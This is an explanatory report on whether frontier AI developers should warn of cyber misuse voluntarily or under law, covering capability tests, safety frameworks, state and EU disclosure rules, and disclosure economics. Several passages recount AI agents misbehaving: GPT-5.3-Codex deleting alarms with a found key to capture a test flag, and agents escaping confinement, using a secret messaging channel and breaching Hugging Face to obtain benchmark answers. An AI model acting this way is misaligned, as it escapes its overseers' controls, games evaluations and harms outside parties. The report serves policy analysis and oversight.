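# Should frontier AI developers warn of cyber misuse voluntarily or only when the law requires it?

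## What developers know about cyber misuse and how they warn of it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. By 2026 their models could do much of the work of breaking into a computer system, from finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it to moving between machines inside the network. Cyber misuse is a person's use of an AI model to attack computer systems without authorisation. Because a developer tests its model before release, it is often the first to know that the model could be used this way. It may also be the first to notice that someone is already trying. A cyber-misuse warning is a developer's statement that people could use its model for cyber misuse, or already have. The dispute is over whether developers should give these warnings voluntarily or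 only when the law requires them.

### Attack and defence draw on the same skill

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Defenders and attackers look for the same vulnerabilities by the same methods, defenders to repair them and attackers to break in. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists penetration testing (breaking into a client's network at the client's request), vulnerability research, large-scale scanning and malware analysis as work that protects systems but can also do harm.

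In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, to a few vetted customers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, and 588 of those were new. OpenAI sent 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers with proposed patches. An intruder with the same model could find the same vulnerabilities and would have no reason to report them.

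Developers therefore cannot simply remove the dangerous part of the skill from a model, but they can train the model to refuse requests that look malicious and can limit its strongest functions to people whose identity they have checked.

### How a developer finds out

Most of what developers know before release comes from capability tests. OpenAI ran three kinds on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model must retrieve a string of text, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. CVE-Bench is a public set of 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI used 34 of them, and the model had to find and exploit each one without seeing the application's source code. In the third test, the Cyber Range, the model must plan and carry out a whole attack on an emulated network. OpenAI counted each of the 15 scenarios as passed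 if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

All three evaluations overstate a model's ability in some respect. Capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted attack paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the Cyber Range had neither active defenders nor the clutter of a network that people have used for years. OpenAI therefore regards excellent results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for its "High" cyber rating.

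After release, a developer can monitor accounts for misuse. OpenAI's automated monitors scan prompts, tool calls and outputs. The company then tallies suspicious activity by account, and human experts review the worst cases. Users who often do high-risk security work must verify their identity. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the company also sent suspicious traffic to an older, weaker model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* guide. Monitoring is the only source that can show actual misuse, though only of the developer's own service.

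Developers also use their models, sometimes heavily, before anyone else can. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a report that its staff were writing software and automating engineering work with an unreleased model more capable than any it sold. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the same report raised Anthropic's rating of one class of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent security incidents involving its models.

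Some discoveries surprise even the testers. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the exercise locked it out. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored the alarms, deleted them and captured the flag, by a route nobody had planned. The public knows of this because OpenAI reported it in the system card.

Outsiders can repeat a capability test if the developer gives them access to the model, but they cannot see the developer's account logs or watch its engineers work. For that information, they depend on what the developer chooses or is compelled to disclose.

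### Safety frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Most published warnings use terms from a safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and the version in force during the events below is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

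In each area OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which further safeguards fall due. For cybersecurity they are these:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must then do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Put strong safeguards against misuse in place before outside release, and tighten its own security |
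| Critical | Find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

A hardened target is a system that its owners have configured and patched to resist attack. A model at the High level makes familiar kinds of attack easier and more frequent, whereas one at the Critical level could make unprecedented kinds possible.

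OpenAI wrote these thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework is an internal policy, as Fortune (2026) notes, and OpenAI can change it. OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The older framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

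The public learns of these findings mainly through the system card, a report on a model's tests, capabilities and risks that the developer publishes with the model. A system card contains only some of what the developer found. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex summarises an internal report on safeguards and leaves out details that attackers could use.

### Five kinds of warning

Cyber-misuse warnings come in five kinds, which differ in what the developer claims to know.

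- A forecast is a prediction that coming models will reach a dangerous level. OpenAI made one in December 2025.
- A threshold declaration is an announcement that a particular model has reached a level in the developer's safety framework, or that the developer cannot rule it out.
- A report of observed misuse describes what people have already done with the model. Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign, in November 2025, belongs here.
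- The announcement of a withheld model tells the public that a model exists and that the developer will keep it, or its strongest functions, from general use. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and the news agency UNB reports that it later limited access to Mythos 5 because the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than human experts.
- In a joint alarm many firms warn together, usually about AI in general and without reference to any signatory's own model.

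One announcement can combine several kinds of warning. When OpenAI declared its model Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, it also withheld the most powerful cyber functions from most users, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Outsiders have to check each kind differently. They can compare a forecast with later events if it is precise enough, and independent testers can examine a threshold declaration, but a report of misuse rests largely on logs that only the developer holds.

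### The forecast of December 2025 and what came of it

OpenAI published *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* on 10 December 2025. Its main evidence was a rise in scores on capture-the-flag challenges, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected later models to continue on this path, so it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cyber capability. It also warned that people might be able to misuse any frontier model in the industry, including those of its competitors.

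Much of the post was about remedies. OpenAI promised tiered access for vetted defenders and an advisory council of security practitioners. It also promised some open-source projects free use of Aardvark, its tool for finding vulnerabilities and proposing patches.

OpenAI had made the same prediction three weeks earlier in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), where it wrote that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". The December post repeated the prediction for a general audience and made High sound more alarming than the framework does. The post describes a High model as one that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. The framework mentions zero-days only under Critical.

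In its forecast, OpenAI did not say when the first High model would arrive or what type of model it would be, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* pointed out. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the driving factor was the models' ability to work for long periods. He also played down the danger somewhat, saying that any defended network would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

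The next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, still fell short of High, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. On 5 February 2026, eight weeks after the forecast, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. But the model had passed the warning marks on all three tests, so OpenAI could not rule High out and applied the safeguards as a precaution. Sam Altman, the chief executive, went further and wrote on X that this was the first model that "hits" High (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

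The scores behind the decision only partly support the forecast. On capture-the-flag challenges, the measure OpenAI had publicized in December, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor. On CVE-Bench it rose from 87% to 90%. The largest gain was on the Cyber Range, where it passed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model and found it strong on bounded tasks, but it completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in Irregular's hardest set. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as a conservative posture. So the forecast came true in the sense that OpenAI treated a model as High, which is weaker than showing that the model was High. OpenAI also set the threshold, made the forecast and judged whether it had come true.

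The next development is better supported, and OpenAI had not predicted it in December. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. It said it spoke so soon because the public and the security community should know of a possible shift in capabilities. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

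OpenAI made the firm declaration on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two zero-days. In tests led by human experts, it built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

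Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, provided a partial independent check. It had built a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra, the released model, took control of the target in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, while OpenAI's previous flagship failed every time. The agents received only an objective, which comes close to the second half of the Critical definition. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute attached many caveats, including that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were on duty, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

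In December 2025 Axios described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release to the public. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical, and stated in an accompanying notice, *Safety overview* (2026), that new safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the previous flagship. The roughly one in twelve attempts that got past the model itself still faced further layers of monitoring. A Critical declaration therefore describes what a model can do without safeguards and does not commit OpenAI to withholding it.

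### The joint letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, between the two announcements about Astra, OpenAI published the broadest warning of the period, an open letter titled *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It was signed by companies that compete in most other areas. OODA Loop's *‘We have a limited window’* reported 116 signatories at the start. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* soon put the number at nearly 130, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and TechInformed later reported more than 150.

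The signatories warn in a few lines that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and that hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet are at risk. In the rest of the document, they ask every organisation to treat cyber defence as an immediate priority for its leaders and to fix its worst weaknesses first. They say security companies should make AI-powered defence affordable for the operators of essential services, and governments should fund those services and share threat intelligence. They also ask frontier AI companies to give defenders model access, money, training and practical help.

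Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* noted that the letter contains no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) covers the letter alongside that summer's incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. The letter itself mentions no incident or particular model, and no signatory admits anything about its own product. The letter asks AI companies to share "credible threat assessments" with governments, security partners and the maintainers of open-source software. It does not ask them to publish warnings.

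### What counts as a warning

An incident report describes a particular event that has already happened, and it usually goes to an authority. A warning can concern something that may never happen. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes this distinction in its monitor of AI events. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* classifies the December forecast as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because no harm had yet occurred. (Software generates these labels, and the OECD does not present them as its official view.) Warnings and incident reports overlap when a developer reports misuse it has observed. A public account of how criminals used a model warns other potential victims, and the same facts become an incident report when the developer sends them to a regulator.

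Vulnerability disclosure means telling the maker or users of a piece of software about a specific flaw in it. It normally stays private until a patch exists, since publishing the flaw early would help attackers. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warned the public about the model while also reporting the two zero-days to the maintainers of the affected software. A developer could do one without the other, either by reporting hundreds of flaws to maintainers without telling anyone that its model had found them, or by announcing a dangerous model without reporting the flaws it found.

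A leaked briefing is hard to classify under this definition. Suppose a developer privately tells officials that its next model will be dangerous, and a newspaper gets hold of the briefing. The developer has given a warning, because it made a statement about misuse, and the warning was voluntary if no law required the briefing. But the developer warned only the officials. The public learned of the danger from a leak, which may have been garbled and left out the evidence. It would be odd to credit the developer with warning the public or to accuse it of telling nobody. A warning is best classified by its intended audience, and this one should count as public only once the developer confirms the story.

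In the other case, in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their confinement and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the agents to target the company. Misuse requires a person to misuse the model, so an account of this breach alone is an incident report, not a warning of misuse. Yet a model that can break into a company unasked could presumably do so on request. In its first account of the breach, OpenAI also said that it expected such incidents to become more common as capable models spread. A developer that draws this kind of inference about what its models could do in other hands is giving a warning as well. Misuse and unauthorised acts by a model call for many of the same precautions, and in *Path to Astra* OpenAI plans for both malicious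 users and unauthorised acts by the model.

### The three main positions

One view is that voluntary warning is enough, because developers know the most about their models and already have their own reasons to speak. Another is that disclosure should wait for a legal requirement, so that every company reports by the same rules and none is put at a disadvantage by being candid while its rivals keep quiet. A third view combines the two, with the law setting a minimum that every developer must disclose and developers continuing to warn voluntarily beyond it. OpenAI, which has issued more than one of the warnings described here, leans toward this third view in asking governments for common rules on transparency and accountability.

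## What the law requires and what it leaves to choice

Warnings range from wholly voluntary to wholly compelled, with several forms in between. Unprompted statements, such as OpenAI's forecast of December 2025, are at the voluntary end. A published promise is slightly closer to compulsion. Critics could hold OpenAI to its first safety framework, published in 2023, although no AI law then required the company to follow it.

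On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI publicly signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can legally enforce it.

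Some commitments fall between voluntary and mandatory because the developer writes them and the law enforces them. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it, but it lets them decide most of what the framework contains. At the mandatory end, the law imposes direct duties that specify what a developer must disclose, to whom and by when.

### The frontier AI laws

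Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 only California's is in force.

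AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share much of their wording. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws reach practically every major frontier developer in the world, because their models are available to users in these states.

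The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Computing power is the main criterion, though the European Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities. The Act's recitals mention offensive cyber capabilities as a systemic risk, as the law firm CMS points out in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. A Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail. Companies choose whether to sign it, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

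| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm |
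| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What others see | Safety framework, report on each new model, yearly anonymised incident summary from 2027 | The same, with the incident summary from 2028 | The same, plus audit findings; framework and audits from 2028, incident summary from 2029 | Summaries of safety documents, where these help to reduce systemic risk |
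| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes; the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In that case the developer must tell the appropriate police or public safety authority.

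Incident reports under these state laws go to officials and do not warn the public. Officials may pass the reports to other parts of government, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The yearly summaries leave out company names. California's legislature justified the secrecy by saying that a report might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

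The public learns more from the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The law does not specify how thorough the assessments must be. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Illinois will go further from 2028 by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this as the main difference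 from the other two states.

The penalties are weaker than the table suggests. In California and New York, the penalty for failing to report an incident applies only to large developers, though smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. Even a company that barely counts as large, with revenue of $500 million, risks only 0.2% of that revenue for one violation in California. The EU's maximum for the same company would be €15 million. CMS calls the Californian fine "hardly a major disincentive".

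SB 53 also bars a developer from punishing staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. This protection does not cover disclosures to the press.

### Why most cyber misuse falls outside the state laws

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

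The statutes cover a cyberattack only if the model acted more or less alone, whereas for weapons it is enough that the model helped a person. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to shut down a chain of hospitals, directing the model at each stage, and causes $2 billion in damage. The developer finds the gang's accounts in its logs, but it probably has no critical safety incident to report because the gang supervised the attack. A prosecutor might argue that a model tricked into ignoring its safeguards has evaded its developer's control, but the statutes do not settle the point. If the damage came to $900 million and nobody was hurt, the incident would fall below the threshold even if the model had acted alone.

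These laws are therefore less likely to require a report the more closely a person directs the model. Anthropic published its account of an espionage campaign in November 2025, before any of the three laws was in force, but publishing a similar account today would probably still be voluntary in the United States.

The EU's rules fit cyber misuse better. The Code of Practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in its own right, even if the model did not act alone, and sets a five-day deadline for the first report.

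### Duties that apply to any American company

No federal law specifically covers disclosure by frontier developers, but some general rules can apply to them. A Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026 describes three. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can pursue a company for deceptive claims, such as inaccurate statements about its safeguards.

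These rules were all in force in December 2026, but they do little to ensure early warning. The SEC rule excludes privately held companies and protects investors, who may lose nothing when a developer's model harms somebody else. Breach-notification laws apply only after personal data has been exposed. The FTC's power comes closest to covering warnings, since it could apply to a company that advertised its model as safe while concealing weaknesses it knew about. This gives the company a reason to make accurate claims but sets no deadline for warning anyone.

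SB 53 similarly prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule covers voluntary statements too, and applies to exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance.

### Was the Hugging Face breach a critical safety incident?

The breach of July 2026 is a useful test case because it was a real attack on an outside company and the public knows an unusual amount about it. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test the offensive cyber skills of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well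 as Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for answers to the benchmark. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the definition that the three states share and conclude that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. Only California's law was in force at the time.

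The definition has four categories, and an incident needs to fit only one. The first covers cases where someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. Nobody was physically hurt here, so this category would not apply even if a thief had copied an entire frontier model. SB 53's whistleblower provisions define the same term more broadly and also count property damage from stolen weights.

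The second category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The breach was similar in kind to such a risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and escaped OpenAI's controls, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI plausibly lost control of its agents, but this caused no injury.

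The fourth category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if the model does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

It is uncertain whether the agents used deception. Arnold and Llerena see a case that they did, because they bypassed the restrictions on OpenAI's evaluation and tried to complete it with stolen information. They also offer a more innocent reading, that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When they wrote in July, there was no public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Adrien Carreira, one of Hugging Face's investigators, gave an account similar to the innocent reading, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break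 things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

Evidence from August makes deception more plausible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents had coordinated on a secret messaging board. But using an unauthorised channel is not necessarily deceptive. The agents might have used it to hide their plans from OpenAI, or only because it was a convenient way to share work. The statutes do not define deception or specify whether a model must intend it.

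There is less doubt that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, since OpenAI wrote that they had circumvented them. But the definition covers only subversion by deceptive techniques, which is harder to show, because an agent can defeat a control by getting through a weak barrier without misleading anyone.

The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. The breach happened during an evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that it switched off safeguards to bring out offensive behaviour. That reply seems weak, because isolating the models makes sense only if OpenAI did not want them to leave the closed environment.

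Arnold and Llerena think the hardest requirement to meet is a material increase in catastrophic risk. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injury, far short of an event that kills 50 people. They add that almost any improvement in a model's capabilities increases its potential to do damage, so greater capability alone cannot meet the requirement.

The legal test is whether the model's behaviour demonstrates a higher risk, regardless of how much harm it caused on this occasion. The definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control, and the agents did both. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the breach demonstrated a risk that had been mostly theoretical. But the statutes give no baseline for "materially increased", so a cautious developer and a reluctant one could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

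If the breach did qualify, it is also unclear when the 15 days began. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. That might count as the moment of discovery. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before. If any of those earlier events was a critical safety incident, OpenAI might have had to report it before Hugging Face noticed anything. In New York and Illinois, the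 deadline will run from the time a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by postponing a formal conclusion.

Even a compulsory report would have contained very little. California's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI eventually published a 37-page technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis at its request. This voluntary account was much fuller than anything SB 53 could have required, but OpenAI set the terms. It asked the outside reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier weeks when it had missed the warning signs.

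Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires developers to answer questions that officials often need a report to answer. A developer must determine whether its model deceived it, or whether an incident shows greater danger, before it knows whether a report is due.

The EU's definition would probably cover an attack like this one more readily, because the Code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. But OpenAI had not released the main model anywhere. CMS notes that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption still covers an internal test that unexpectedly reaches real companies.

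### A dangerous capability that has not yet hurt anyone

Suppose a developer's tests show that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, but nobody has misused the model and it has not deceived its developer or escaped. This finding fits none of the four categories of critical safety incident. The general American rules do not require an announcement either. According to the Reuters explainer, a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in testing unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, consumer harm or an industry-specific rule.

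SB 53's requirements depend on whether the developer releases the model. A large developer that does so must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report. But that rule covers only catastrophic risks as the law defines them, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover help for human hackers. Making the model available to selected customers also counts as release, unless they receive it mainly for development or evaluation. A developer therefore cannot avoid the report merely by restricting access to a few companies that use the model in their work.

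If the developer keeps the model to itself, it need not tell the public anything. It must, however, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and cover risks from the developer's own use, so they need not address what criminals might do with the model later. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) finds that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose or make public.

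A voluntary announcement can give the public more notice than the law requires. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to publish its assessment of Astra on the day of release, but the company first warned the public nearly four weeks earlier.

European law applies at an earlier stage than American law, but it does not guarantee a public warning either. Signatories of the Code must complete a full systemic risk assessment two weeks before they place a model on the EU market, and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. CMS doubted whether these rules applied to Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic withheld it from general release. Anthropic announced the model voluntarily, in the sense that it could have said nothing about the model's hacking abilities until it was ready to sell it more widely.

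Forecasts about future models and joint warnings such as the letter of August 2026 are even further from anything the law requires. The state laws tie their duties to a particular release or incident, and these statements usually concern neither.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Under California's SB 53, a developer takes on a legal duty when it makes a promise in its framework. If it promises to announce every model that crosses a certain threshold, the state can fine it for failing to do so. GPT-5.3-Codex, released five weeks after the law took effect, became an early test of how binding such promises are in practice.

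OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* summarises the allegation: OpenAI released the model without certain safeguards that, some argued, the High classification required. These were safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging its overseers' work, rather than against malicious users.

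Fortune reported in February 2026 that OpenAI denied any violation. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the additional safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long period. Its indirect tests and its own experts' judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

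The case depends on what the framework means and whether OpenAI was right about the model. OpenAI wrote the framework and ran the tests, so it had considerable influence over both. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it applied safeguards against misuse as a precaution. But when it lacked a direct test of autonomy, it accepted indirect evidence that the model fell short. Treating the two uncertainties differently may have been sensible because the risks were different, but it shows how hard it is for an outsider to prove a breach when the promise leaves room for judgement.

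Americans for Responsible Innovation says the episode shows that a framework's language can be ambiguous enough to let a developer put release ahead of its own safety process. SB 53 also lets a developer materially change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the new promises to be as strong as the old ones.

Before 2026, a company accused of breaking its framework faced mainly damage to its reputation, along with a possible FTC case for deception. Under SB 53, failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation, and the exception for statements made in good faith does not cover it. Only California's Attorney General can bring the case, however, so the Midas Project cannot sue under the act.

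## Whether silence gives a developer away

American law lets a developer keep quiet about most of what it learns about cyber misuse, so anyone who relies on voluntary warning has to explain why a developer would speak. Economists have an explanation that does not depend on good character. If outsiders assume the worst about a firm that says nothing, every firm except the very worst does better by reporting honestly. Economists call this unraveling, because firms break their silence one after another. It is the strongest theoretical case against a mandate, but it depends on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

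### How unraveling works

Grossman (1981) explained the idea with a box of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may be vague on the label but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. They should treat an unlabelled box as empty. Since buyers will pay only for the smallest number the label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

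Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion, in which a salesman faces a buyer or a regulated firm faces its regulator. The salesman or firm can withhold data but cannot falsify it. If communication is free and the buyer or regulator can detect any withholding, their best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever is missing is very unfavourable. The salesman or firm then does best to disclose everything.

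In the AI version of the argument, there are many developers, each with a model whose safety is a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers are evenly spread over that range. Each developer knows its own number, can prove it at no cost, and wants outsiders to rate its model as safe as possible. Outsiders know all this.

Suppose every developer is silent at first. Outsiders can only guess the average, 0.5, for every model. A developer at 0.8 is better than its rating, so it discloses, and so does every other developer above 0.5. Those still silent lie between 0 and 0.5, so outsiders lower their guess to 0.25. Developers above 0.25 then gain by disclosing, the guess falls to 0.125, and it keeps halving.

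Developers don't have to go through these rounds, because they can work out where the process ends. Suppose everyone below some cut-off t stays silent. Outsiders rate the silent developers at their average, t/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so t = t/2, which holds only if t = 0. Everyone therefore discloses except a developer at the very bottom, to which disclosure makes no difference.

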